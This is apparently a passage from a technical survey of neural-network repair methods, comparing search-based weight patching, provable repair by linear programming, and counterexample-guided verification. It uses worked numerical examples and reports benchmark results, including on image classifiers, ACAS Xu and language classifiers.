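The 2019 result, in which changing random weights never repaired an image, is weaker evidence for the localization than it seems. The random baseline changed only as many weights as there were failing inputs, and that experiment had one. The traffic-sign network has 43 outputs, and correcting an error means raising the output for the right class or lowering the one for the wrong class. Only two in 43 of the last layer's weights feed those outputs, so in 30 runs the baseline would have picked a useful weight once or twice.

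The journal version has a fairer baseline, which changes the same number of weights as Arachne, between 8 and 14, but picks them at random. The baseline repaired 1.7% of the given CIFAR-10 errors, compared with 10.8% for Arachne, 5.4% of the Fashion-MNIST errors, compared with 8.7%, and 0.9% of the traffic-sign errors, compared with 13.0%. The localization clearly helps, though on Fashion-MNIST the gap is modest and the random patches broke fewer correct answers.

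Both comparisons show that the chosen weights influence the output, but not that they caused the error. In the last layer, the gradient is large for any weight that connects a strongly active neuron to one of the competing outputs, so Arachne will find such weights for every wrong answer, whatever produced it. If the photograph shows a dog and the person who labelled it made a mistake, the formula still returns a list of suspicious weights, and the search may well "repair" them. Sohn and colleagues say that the weight with the highest impact is not necessarily the cause, which is why they treat impact and gradient as separate goals.

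The journal version includes one test in which the faulty weight was known. The researchers added noise to a single weight until at least 0.1% of the test answers changed, then checked how high Arachne ranked it. On Fashion-MNIST, the probability that the altered weight outranked a randomly chosen one was 0.9945, compared with 0.924 when ranking by the gradient alone and 0.47 for a random order. But that network has 79,400 weights, so on average more than 400 of them ranked above the altered one, and Arachne changes about eight. The researchers also picked the weight from those with above-average gradients, which makes it easier for a gradient-based method to find.

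### Using the training history

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, looked for evidence of cause in the training run. They compare the network after its last epoch with the version one epoch earlier. Some inputs have gone from right to wrong (regressed) and others from wrong to right (improved). NeuRecover then selects

(*B*_reg ∩ *F*_reg ∩ *W*_diff) \ (*B*_imp ∩ *F*_imp).

*B* and *F* are the weights with the largest gradients and forward impacts on the regressed or improved inputs, and *W*_diff contains the weights that changed most in the last epoch. NeuRecover picks weights that changed a lot and matter for the new errors, except those that matter for the new successes.

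The timing is better evidence than a high gradient, but many answers switch between right and wrong in any epoch. One CIFAR-10 network lost about 488 correct answers in its last epoch and gained 477. The direct test would restore the earlier values and check whether the lost answers return. NeuRecover instead uses particle swarm optimization to search for new values.

Its fitness replaces the counts with shares, so the sizes of the two sets no longer matter:

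(*N*_fixed/|*I*_fail| + 1)/(*L*_fail + 1) + α(*N*_kept/|*I*_pass| + 1)/(*L*_pass + 1).

In this formula, α multiplies the passing inputs, the reverse of its role in the journal version of Arachne. With α at 5, the unrepaired network in the earlier table scores 9.42. The patch that fixes three of five failing inputs and breaks three of 200 passing ones now scores higher, at 9.91, and the patch that breaks 60 of 200 scores lower, at 7.43.

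Tokui and colleagues tested the tools on cat images that three CIFAR-10 networks misclassified as dogs. They reimplemented the 2019 version of Arachne because its code was not available. For retraining, they trained the networks from scratch with the failing images added to the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Network | NeuRecover: repaired | broken | Arachne: repaired | broken | Retraining: repaired | broken |
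|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | 12.4 | 1.8 | 37.6 | 6.5 | 35.9 | 12.7 |
| VGG16 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.2 | 3.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 |
| VGG19 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 49.4 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

The two rates are percentages of very different totals. On VGG16, NeuRecover fixed about 16 of 339 targeted errors and broke about 40 of some 8,090 correct answers, or 0.5%. Accuracy still rose by a third of a percentage point, so the patch must also have corrected several dozen untargeted errors. When Tokui and colleagues targeted all errors instead of one type, retraining gave better overall accuracy than NeuRecover on all nine networks they report.

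In the experiments, NeuRecover's way of scoring patches did more to limit broken answers than its use of weight changes in localization. When Tokui and colleagues kept its choice of weights but went back to Arachne's fitness formula, the break rate rose on eight of nine networks, to as much as 34.7%. When they instead ignored how much each weight had changed, the break rate rose on only five.

### Search-based repair in 2025 and 2026

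Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried the approach at Fujitsu, where NeuRecover originated, on a network that sorts photographs of cars into seven classes. Nobody had saved the network's training history, so they selected weights that matter for the failing images and not for the passing ones, and started half of the particles at the trained values. In some settings, they gave a fitness of zero to any patch that made the network misclassify even one sampled passing image.

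They tried 66 settings with ten runs each. For partly hidden cars, overall accuracy held up, but every setting broke some correct answers. For views from the front or back, some settings broke no correct answers but improved accuracy only slightly. When they required that no correct answers break in either the training or the test data, the patches repaired very few images, sometimes one or none. Some of these patches left the weights almost unchanged. Unlike repair by linear programming, a search cannot guarantee its result even on the images it was given.

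Doubling the sample of passing images from 500 to 1,000 unexpectedly increased the number of correct answers that the repair broke. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that each broken image then lowers the fitness score half as much. Anyone who reuses their formula should also check the loss terms, which as printed divide the loss after the repair by the loss before it. This rewards a patch for increasing the loss, although the text describes the reverse.

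Kim and colleagues list other tools that change the weights of a trained model. These include GenMuNN, which ranks weights by their effect on predictions, and I-Repair, which tries to limit how its changes affect inputs the model already gets right.

RepTran, the 2026 tool for vision transformers, keeps Arachne's two numbers but multiplies each by the score of the neuron that the weight belongs to. It then adds the two products in adjustable proportions and selects the weights with the highest totals, instead of using a Pareto front. It searches for new values with differential evolution, using a fitness function that averages over each set of inputs to avoid the problem with set sizes.

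Ishimoto and colleagues report that RepTran takes an average of 476 seconds per repair, against 621 for the original Arachne. RepTran's highest repair rate on any of the 18 benchmarks was 95.2%, and Arachne's was 44.4%. RepTran beat the random baseline on every benchmark, but that baseline has the same limits here as it did for Arachne. The test data contain only 8 to 42 images with each targeted error, so in the smallest benchmarks a single image changes the repair rate by 12.5 percentage points.

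## Solving for a guaranteed repair

A search like Arachne's can end without correcting even the inputs in the repair set. Constraint-based repair instead writes each required answer as an inequality in the unknown weight changes and gives the inequalities to a solver. The solver either returns changes that satisfy all the inequalities, usually the smallest such changes, or proves that none exist.

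### The smallest repair is not unique

Take the last layer of a classifier with two classes. Let *h* be the activations that enter the layer, and let *w* be the weights of the correct class minus those of the other class. The correct class wins if *w* · *h* is at least 0. With *w* = (1, −2, 0) and *h* = (1, 1, 1), the score is −1 and the network fails. A change δ to the weights repairs it if

(*w* + δ) · *h* = −1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ ≥ 0.

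If the size of a repair is the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), the smallest repairs have size 1. The table shows four of them and their results on the similar failing input (1, 1, 0).

| Change | New weights | Score on (1, 1, 1) | Score on (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to weight 1 | (2, −2, 0) | 0, repaired | 0, repaired |
| Add 1 to weight 2 | (1, −1, 0) | 0, repaired | 0, repaired |
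| Add 1 to weight 3 | (1, −2, 1) | 0, repaired | −1, still wrong |
| Add ⅓ to each weight | (1.33, −1.67, 0.33) | 0, repaired | −0.33, still wrong |

The guarantee for all four repairs covers only the input (1, 1, 1). If we measure a repair's size by its largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm), the repair in the last row is the unique smallest, but it still fails on the similar input.

Adding (1, 1, 0) to the constraints rules out the last two rows. No further input can distinguish the other two, because (2, −2, 0) is twice (1, −1, 0), which makes the two classifiers agree on every input. The network's classifications therefore can't show whether weight 1 or weight 2 was at fault.

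### Repair as a verification problem

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, look for the smallest change to a network that makes it give the required answers on a list of inputs. They change only one layer, because changing several would multiply unknown weights from different layers together and make the problem very hard to solve. For each listed input, the activations entering that layer stay the same, so the weight changes can be treated as the inputs of a new network. Existing verification tools can then search for a repair by checking whether some input within given bounds produces a given kind of output.

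Their example has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs. On the input (3, 4), the sums in the hidden neurons are −5 and 2, the outputs are −2 and 2, and class 2 wins. To make class 1 win by changing the first layer, the changes *w*₁ to *w*₄ must satisfy

ReLU(3*w*₁ + 4*w*₃ − 5) ≥ ReLU(3*w*₂ + 4*w*₄ + 2).

A binary search finds the smallest bound on the changes. A solution exists if each weight can move by 0.5, but not if each can move by only 0.25, because the second sum then can't fall below 0.25 while the first stays negative. Repeated halving leads to 2/7, or about 0.286, where the second sum and both outputs are exactly 0. The condition allows ties, so this counts as a repair, although it only switches off the one active neuron. An engineer who wants a clear win for class 1 has to require a margin.

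To cover a whole safety requirement, Goldberger and colleagues repair the known violations, run a verifier, add any new violation to the list and repeat. If the loop ends, the requirement holds everywhere. The method needs a copy of the network for each listed input, and solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), which presents a competing method, reports that Goldberger and colleagues' method repaired only three points on an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extends the approach to changes in several layers.

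### Activation patterns as the target

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) repairs either the last layer or an earlier one. To repair an earlier layer, the solver needs a target inside the network. NNrepair gets this target from Prophecy, a tool that learns rules about which neurons are on and off when the network answers correctly. *Prophecy* (2025) calls these rules the "oracle" for the repair.

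NNrepair also does its own fault localization. It marks a neuron as suspicious if its state on a failing input differs from the pattern for the correct class. It then computes the forward impact (activation times weight, as in Arachne) of each weight entering that neuron, and scores the weight by the average size of this impact on failing inputs minus the average size on passing inputs. The solver can change only the top-scoring 10% of these weights.

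In their worked example, a neuron receives 2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875 on a failing input, but the pattern for the right class requires it to be off. The weight −1.5 has the higher score, 2.81 against 2.0, so the solver looks for a change δ with

5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 ≤ 0.

Any δ below about −0.32 works, and the paper uses −0.4. But the network's two outputs were tied at 12.69 on this input, and the tie-breaking rule selected the wrong class. Lowering the neuron's activation even slightly would have corrected the answer, so satisfying the pattern required a much larger change than fixing the failure did.

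In the experiments, the patterns also missed most correctly classified inputs. The average pattern matched between 1,013 and 2,502 of roughly 6,000 training inputs per class, so a mismatch is weak evidence that a neuron is at fault. Satisfying the pattern makes the right answer likely but does not guarantee it, whereas repairs to the last layer constrain the answers directly.

To keep the problems small, NNrepair solves for one class at a time and then combines the repaired networks. One way to combine them is to average the weight changes, but the average may not satisfy any of the original inequalities. The largest gain was on an MNIST network with a backdoor, where accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 10.4% to 55.9%. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy rose by 0.16 percentage points.

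### Separating the two jobs of a weight

Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to repair any single layer with linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities and takes polynomial time. They illustrate it with a small network that, for inputs *x* between 0 and 2, computes

−ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1).

Let *a* be the weight on *x* in the second neuron, currently 1. At *x* = 0.75, raising *a* has no effect until it reaches 4/3, when the neuron switches on and the output starts to rise. The weight affects both whether the neuron is on and how much it contributes. In a large network, each combination of on and off neurons gives a different equation, and there are far too many combinations to check.

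Their solution is a decoupled network, which has two copies of the weights. The activation copy keeps the original weights and decides which neurons are on. The value copy follows those decisions and computes the output, and the repair changes only this copy. At *x* = 0.75, the second neuron now stays off whatever *a* is. At *x* = 1.5 it stays on, and the output is 1.5*a* − 2.5, a straight line. In general, if Δ contains the changes to one layer of the value copy,

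*N*′(*x*) = *N*(*x*) + *J*ₓΔ,

where *J*ₓ holds the slopes of the output with respect to that layer's weights. The equation is exact, so requirements such as "this output is larger than the others" become linear inequalities in Δ. For a smooth activation function such as tanh, the activation copy determines a tangent line that replaces the curve.

Suppose the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at *x* = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at *x* = 1.5. Let *p* and *q* be the changes to the weights on *x* in the first and second neuron, and *r* the change to the second neuron's bias. The solver minimises |*p*| + |*q*| + |*r*| subject to

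−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5*p* ≤ −0.8,

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5*p* + 1.5*q* + *r* ≤ 0.

The solution is *p* = 0.6, *q* = 1.13 and *r* = 0. The solver changes *q* instead of *r* because changing *q* by 1 changes the output by 1.5, while changing *r* by 1 changes it by only 1. Like Arachne's gradient, the solver favours weights with a strong effect on the output, whether or not they were faulty.

The repaired weights also work only in the decoupled network. In an ordinary network, the new *q* would switch on the second neuron at *x* = 0.5, and the output there would be −0.73, outside the required range.

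### Repairing points and repairing regions

Point repair covers a finite list of inputs, while polytope repair covers every input in a region with flat sides, such as a line segment or a polygon.

Suppose the output of the same small network must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every *x* from 0.5 to 1.5. The original output is −0.5 at *x* = 0.5, which is allowed, and −1 at *x* = 1.5, which is too low. A point repair of these two inputs can set *p* = −0.133, but the output at *x* = 1 is then −0.87, which is below the −0.8 limit.

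Polytope repair adds a constraint wherever a neuron switches on or off, which here happens at *x* = 1. The output is linear between these points, so it stays in the allowed range if it does at both ends of each segment. The solution becomes *p* = −0.2, with outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at *x* = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The activation copy keeps the switching points in place. This method requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, whereas point repair also works with tanh and sigmoid.

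The number of switching points can grow very quickly with the dimension of the region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur tested only lines and two-dimensional slices. They repaired an MNIST network with 88,010 weights and biases on 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to a foggy version of it. The lines produced 16,024 points, and the repair took 18 seconds in the last layer and 11 minutes in the layer before it.

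One repair of an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, covered ten flat slices of the region to which one safety requirement applies. It took 21 seconds. The guarantee holds for every point on those slices but not for the rest of the region, although the repair also removed most of the violations sampled there.

### Scaling up

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) presents PRoViT, which repairs the last layer of an image classifier by linear programming without adding a second copy of the weights. With *n* classes and *p* activations entering the last layer, the standard program has *n* × *p* + *n* unknowns, or 769,000 for ViT-B/16, which has 1,000 classes and 768 activations. PRoViT changes only the weights of classes that occur in the repair set, so ten classes need 7,690 unknowns. It also requires the new score of the correct class to exceed all of the original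 scores, which keeps the unchanged classes from scoring highest. PRoViT repaired 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds, while the standard program ran out of memory above 700 images.

PRoViT did less well when Ishimoto and colleagues compared it with their own method, RepTran. The pure linear-programming version timed out on five of nine benchmarks that used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, even though the repair sets were small. Both linear-programming versions broke about as few correct answers as RepTran, but RepTran was 51% to 90% faster. Ishimoto and colleagues applied every method to the feed-forward layer of the final block, whereas PRoViT was designed for the classifier's last layer, which may explain some of the difference.

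Other work has scaled up the repair of regions. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a successor to Provable Repair, guarantees correct behaviour throughout a region and changes only the original weights. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tested both methods on VGG19 and ResNet18, using regions of slightly altered CIFAR-10 images. It reports results for Provable Repair (2021) on up to 200 repairs, while the 2023 method and the paper's own method, PatchPro, completed all 1,000.

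*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses interval bounds, which are computed by passing a range of values through the network instead of a single input. For example, with the repaired weights (2, −2, 0), if *h*₁ lies between 1 and 1.5 and *h*₂ between 0.5 and 1, the score lies between 0 and 2, so the correct class wins for every combination. Ma and colleagues use such bounds to guide the repair towards giving the same answer for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. They report that the fairness repair generalizes to as much as 93.16% of the whole input space.

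### A guarantee for language classifiers

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs BERT and DistilBERT, two language models that classify text, by changing the 768 × 768 weight matrix just before the final classification layer. The activation function between that matrix and the final layer makes the problem non-linear, so WARP replaces the function with its tangent. It then uses quadratic programming, which minimises a sum of squares subject to linear inequalities, to find the smallest weight change. It updates the weights and repeats the process.

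The failing texts must end up with a margin of at least 1 over the strongest wrong class, and a list of correctly classified texts must keep a margin of at least 0.3. The guarantee depends on the tangent approximation, so Hsu and colleagues checked it on the real networks. All 310 failing texts met their margin. Sixteen of the 2,000 texts on the list fell slightly short, but the networks still classified them correctly. Repairs took 9 to 77 seconds.

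The failing texts were adversarial, meaning that someone had altered them to mislead the network. Repair lowered accuracy on ordinary held-out reviews from about 98% to between 91% and 93%, and on textual entailment, a harder task, from 99% to between 84% and 86%. Without the list of texts to preserve, accuracy on the reviews dropped to about 1%. The reviews have only two classes, so the repair had reversed almost every answer while still meeting its guarantee on the failing texts.

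The margin also lets WARP certify a small region around each repaired text, measured in the activations that enter the repaired layer. For example, the weights (1, −2, 2) give the input (1, 1, 1) a score of 1. Moving the input by a distance *d* changes the score by at most 3*d*, so the score stays positive at any distance below ⅓. The failing input (1, 1, 0) is at a distance of 1, outside this region, and its score is still −1. On the DistilBERT review classifier, the typical distance from an adversarial text to the nearest repaired text was about 37 times the certified radius.

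### What remains to be located

The solver decides how to change the weights, but someone usually has to tell it which layer to change.

| Method | Where it makes the change | Guarantee covers | Largest case and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberger and colleagues | a layer the user chooses | listed inputs | three points on ACAS Xu after days, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur |
| NNrepair | a layer the user chooses, then scored neurons and weights | selected inputs of one class | 890,000 weights; up to an hour per class to build the constraints and a minute to solve them |
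| Provable Repair | a layer the user chooses | listed inputs, lines or flat slices | 727,626 weights; 752 images in 8.5 minutes |
| PRoViT | last layer | listed images | ViT-B/16; 2,000 images in 24 minutes |
| WARP | layer before the last | listed texts and a small region around each | BERT; 105 texts in 77 seconds |

PRoViT and WARP repair a fixed layer, chosen because it suits the solver and gives good results, not because a test showed that the fault was there. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried repairing each of ten layers of SqueezeNet, an image classifier. With up to 400 images in the repair set, each layer could be repaired to correct all of them. A layer with thousands of adjustable weights can often satisfy a few hundred requirements whether or not it caused the failures.

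A proof that no repair exists is more informative because it rules out a layer as the place for a single-layer repair, although the fault could still have started there. With 752 images, the solver proved that two of the ten layers could not be repaired on their own, and it ran out of time on a third. On the ACAS Xu slices, only the last layer had a repair.

The size of the smallest repair doesn't identify the faulty layer either. In the example from Goldberger and colleagues, the first layer needs changes of at most 0.286, and the last layer needs changes of 1. With ReLU, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the last layer's by 10 leaves the network's outputs the same. But the required changes become 2.86 and 0.1, so the last layer now has the smaller repair.

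## Checking whether a repair generalizes

A solver can guarantee that the repaired network gives the right answer on every input in the repair set, but users will mostly give it other inputs. Automated program repair, in which a tool searches for a code change that makes a set of tests pass, has the same problem. A change can pass the tests without fixing the bug, which researchers call patch overfitting.

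The faulty middle() function shows how this happens. Its line 6 returns y instead of x, which makes the test middle(2, 1, 3) fail. If a tool changes the line to return y + 1, that test passes. The other three original tests don't run the line, so they still pass, but middle(5, 1, 9) now returns 2 instead of 5. The fifth test, middle(1, 1, 3), exposes the bad patch because it now returns 2 instead of 1. The same test weakened the link between line 6 and the failure, so a test that makes localization harder can still be useful for judging the repair.

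A repair also has to beat simpler alternatives. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), small language models got a second attempt at programming tasks in Python, SQL and shell after a visible check rejected their first answer. Some wrong programs apparently passed the check. Asking for a fresh answer raised the success rate. Showing the model its error and asking it to fix the program worked better than a fresh answer for only some models, and no comparison remained significant after the planned statistical correction.

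A patch to a network can overfit in the same way as a patch to a program. In the two-class example, adding 1 to the third weight corrected the repair input but left a similar one wrong. A developer can see that "return y + 1" makes no sense, but nobody can judge a changed weight by reading it. The overfitting can be detected only by testing the network on inputs that weren't used to compute the repair.

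### How to test a repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur use two measures besides accuracy on the repair set:

generalization = accuracy on the generalization set after the repair − accuracy before it,

drawdown = accuracy on the drawdown set before the repair − accuracy after it.

The drawdown set contains inputs unlike those in the repair set, usually ones that the network handled well. A thorough test would go as follows:

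1. Describe the class of failures, such as foggy digits, and collect more of them than the repair needs.
2. Split them before computing anything. Use some as the repair set, some to choose settings such as the layer, and the rest as the generalization set.
3. Set aside ordinary inputs as the drawdown set.
4. Repeat the repair with different repair sets and random seeds, and on several trained copies of the network.
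5. Run the same tests on a fine-tuned network, on a network retrained from scratch with the repair set added to its data, and on a network in which the same method changed the same number of randomly chosen weights.

Fine-tuning shows whether the special method was needed, and retraining shows roughly how much improvement the data allow. Random weights show whether localization helped.

The mix of inputs can also change after a network is deployed. Nakagawa and colleagues simulated this in their study of car photographs, which used separate training, validation, repair and test data. They cut the share of problem photographs in the training data and raised it in the repair data.

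### Provable Repair on unseen inputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested Provable Repair, their linear-programming method, on three tasks. They compared it with fine-tuning all the weights until the network got every repair input right, and with a gentler version of fine-tuning that changes one layer, penalises large changes, and stops when accuracy falls on a held-out quarter of the repair set. They did not test full retraining or randomly chosen weights.

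The first task used SqueezeNet, reduced to nine image classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of about 500 ordinary validation images, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection of images that modern classifiers often get wrong. The researchers repaired each of ten layers separately. The table shows the drawdown on the ordinary images in percentage points, with fine-tuning at two batch sizes.

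| Images in repair set | Provable Repair, best layer | Provable Repair, worst layer | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 15.4 | 13.4 |

Repairing later layers consistently did less damage than repairing earlier ones, sometimes far less. But the researchers picked the best layer using the same 500 images on which they measured drawdown, so the drawdown they report for that layer is probably too low. An engineer would also have to find the best layer, and repairing all ten in sequence took over four hours with 752 images, longer than either fine-tuning run.

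This task has no generalization set, because the difficult photographs share no feature that a repair could be expected to learn. But the smaller runs left hundreds of those photographs unused, and the researchers could have tested the repaired networks on them. The gentler fine-tuning stops when accuracy on the held-back photographs falls, and it never got more than 28% of the repair set right, so such a test might have shown that learning some of these photographs does little for the others.

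The second task has a clear class of failures, foggy digits. An MNIST network that was 96.5% accurate on clean digits was only 19.5% accurate on 10,000 foggy ones. The repair set consisted of 10 to 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to its foggy version. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on foggy digits, then on clean ones.

| Lines in repair set | Provable Repair, layer 2 of 3 | Provable Repair, last layer | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 |
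|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +30.7 / −1.3 | +32.1 / −5.7 | +27.5 / −8.3 | +4.2 / −56.0 |
| 25 | +35.5 / −1.8 | +38.3 / −5.5 | +51.0 / −3.8 | +22.4 / −36.5 |
| 50 | +38.3 / −2.6 | +44.5 / −5.9 | +55.8 / −4.7 | −8.2 / −85.2 |
| 100 | +42.9 / −2.4 | +46.0 / −5.9 | +60.0 / −3.2 | +37.7 / −31.4 |

Provable Repair raised accuracy on unseen foggy digits from about 20% to 50% using only ten digits, so the patch did more than memorise its repair set. With 25 lines or more, though, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate beat the last-layer repair on both generalization and drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe fine-tuning's lead in generalization as slight and coming with higher drawdown, but with 100 lines it led the layer 2 repair by 17 points, with only 0.8 points more drawdown. Provable Repair does guarantee the correct answer at every level of fog on the 100 lines. It also needs no learning rate,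 whereas fine-tuning at the higher rate ended with near-chance accuracy on 50 lines.

These repairs are worth making only if fog is common enough. Suppose all other inputs resemble the clean digits. With 100 lines, the last-layer repair gains 46.0 points on foggy digits and loses 5.9 on clean ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than 5.9/(46.0 + 5.9), or about 11%, of inputs are foggy. For the layer 2 repair and the better fine-tuning run, the threshold is about 5%.

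The third task was the ACAS Xu repair on ten flat slices of the region that one safety requirement covers. The researchers collected 5,466 other violations from randomly chosen slices for the generalization set, and the same number of correctly handled points for the drawdown set.

| Method | Unseen violations fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Provable Repair, last layer | 5,176 | 0 |
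| Fine-tuning, all weights | 5,250 | 650 |
| Gentler fine-tuning, either of the last two layers | 5,466 | under 1% (at most 54) |

The gentler fine-tuning generalized best, but it increased the number of errors on the repair set. Both fine-tuning methods used points sampled from the ten slices. The original network got three of these points wrong, while the networks produced by the gentler version got between 10 and 50 wrong. Those networks fixed every violation in the generalization set, but an engineer who needs every point on the slices to be safe can't use them. When applied to any earlier layer, the gentler version fixed less than 10% of the unseen violations.

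### Repairing until the verifier finds nothing

If a written requirement defines the class of failures, a verifier can check the whole region of inputs instead of a sample. Counterexample-guided repair, the method Goldberger and colleagues use, alternates between repair and verification until the verifier finds no more counterexamples, which are inputs where the repaired network still violates the requirement.

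*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies when the loop of finding counterexamples and repairing them ends. One of its examples is a model with a single parameter θ and output θ − *x*, which must be at least 0 for every *x* from 0 to 1. θ starts at 0, and each repair sets it to the value closest to 0 that satisfies all the counterexamples so far. If the verifier returns the worst violation, it finds *x* = 1, the repair sets θ to 1, and the loop ends. If the verifier stops at any violation, it might instead return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, always staying below 1/2. Each repair sets θ to the latest counterexample, so θ never reaches 1/2, the loop never ends, and *x* = 1 still violates the requirement.

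Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons, provided that the verifier returns the worst violation and the input region is a box (for linear models, any bounded region with flat sides will do). A worst violation then always exists at one of the region's finitely many corners. In a larger network, it can lie anywhere inside the region and move when the weights change. They show that the loop can run forever if the region is unbounded, but could not settle whether it always ends for networks with bounded regions, the usual case in practice.

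The theoretical risk that the loop never terminates caused no failures in any of the experiments. One experiment tried to repair 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated one requirement, with a limit of three hours each. The loop repaired all 34 with the verifier that stops at any violation, and 28 with the one that searches for the worst violation. The other six ran out of time because finding the worst violation takes longer.

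A proof covers only the written requirement, so the drawdown test is still necessary. Boetius and colleagues compared each repaired network with the original on more than 24 million grid points, leaving out the violations. The typical repaired network gave the same advice on 99.5% of them. The advice changed on the other 0.5%, about 120,000 points, although the requirement did not call for it. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) builds a similar check into the repair loop. The method computes every region of inputs that leads to an unsafe output, adds the corners of those regions to the training data with corrected outputs, and retrains. It stops only when the network is verified safe and its performance is above a set threshold.

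A repair may still exist when a loop stops without finding one. For linear regression models that look up positions in a database, Boetius and colleagues could list the corners in advance and solve the whole problem at once. Their method met the stricter of two error limits for 72% of the models and showed that the rest could not meet it. Two loop-based tools, limited to two and five rounds, met that limit for 58% and 30%.

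### When the mistake comes before the failure

A network that controls a physical system can make its mistake well before anything visibly goes wrong. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the controller hasn't started braking by 30 metres from an obstacle, a crash is unavoidable. Repairing only the last action before the crash would not prevent it, so the repair has to change what the controller does at 40 metres or more.

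Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, which searches backwards for that earlier action. It works on controllers that divide the possible situations into a finite number of cells and take one action in each. The verifier computes, step by step, which situations the system can reach. If one of these is unsafe, ReachECO looks for other actions that keep the system safe. If there are none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence one step longer. It then chooses actions that satisfy the requirements from all the repairs together, and resumes checking from the earliest step that the changes affect.

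Because requirements accumulate, a new repair cannot undo an old one and bring back the violation it fixed. Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always stops, since there are finitely many cells, actions and steps. It returns either a controller certified safe or "unknown". An "unknown" result doesn't mean that the controller is unsafe, because the verifier overestimates what the system can reach and can therefore raise false alarms.

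In the main experiment, a car had to follow another without hitting it. Some methods were given information in advance about which situations make a crash unavoidable. The table shows averages over several trained controllers, except for the local patch, which was tried on one network. The times for methods without a certificate exclude verification.

| Method | Told which situations are lost | Certified safe | Seconds | Actions changed |
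|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8% |
| Verifier and fine-tuning, same type of controller | yes | yes | 25 | 97% |
| Verifier and fine-tuning, ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 | 48% |
| Verifier and local patch, ReLU network | yes | not checkable | 88 | 1% |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only repair | no | yes | 19 | 13% |
| Fine-tuning without a verifier, ReLU network | no | no | 47 | 41% |

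Both fine-tuning loops ended with a certificate, so retraining doesn't necessarily keep moving the violation around. But they changed far more behaviour than the local patch, which changed the least but turned the ReLU network into a type that the verifier could not handle. ReachECO also raised the average reward on the driving task from 2,434 to 3,861, so in this case the repair improved the controller's ordinary performance.

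Another of their controllers drove safely in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it by changing 39 cells. A sampled generalization set would have contained no failures. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the violation may be a rare event the simulations missed or a false alarm. Their systems also have few dimensions, and they name scaling to larger systems as the main open problem.

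### Stopgap or cure

The results on foggy digits partly support Sohn and colleagues' view that a patch is a stopgap until retraining. After the best guaranteed repair, the network still got about a third of unseen foggy digits wrong. When the number of lines rose from 10 to 100, the gain from repairing one layer grew by 12 to 14 points, while the gain from fine-tuning all the weights at the lower learning rate grew by 32. One layer may not have enough capacity to learn the whole class. Successive patches can also make a network worse overall, as Arachne's did.

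The ACAS Xu results, by contrast, support the view that a small patch can remove a class of failures. Changing one layer fixed 95% of unseen violations and broke nothing in the drawdown set. A certified repair removes every failure in the class, within the limits of the requirement and of the model of the physical system. In both cases the class has an exact definition, unlike "photographs that classifiers often get wrong", and there is no evidence that patching some of those photographs helps with the rest.

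Retraining doesn't guarantee a repair that generalizes either. Vares and Johnson argue that fine-tuning, adversarial training and pruning often produce fixes that don't generalize, because they rely on correlations. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) tested repairs by retraining on every legal input of two small tasks, so the tests could not miss a failure. On a counting task with 335,922 inputs, enriching the training data removed every failure with all five random seeds. On a sorting task with 19,530 inputs, the first recipe corrected the five targeted lists with every seed but increased the total number of failures. A later recipe produced a network with no failures from one seed, but another seed had 68. With a larger share of added examples, the seed that had produced no failures had 14. The perfect network was the best of about 30 exploratory runs, so the paper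 does not claim a reliable repair.

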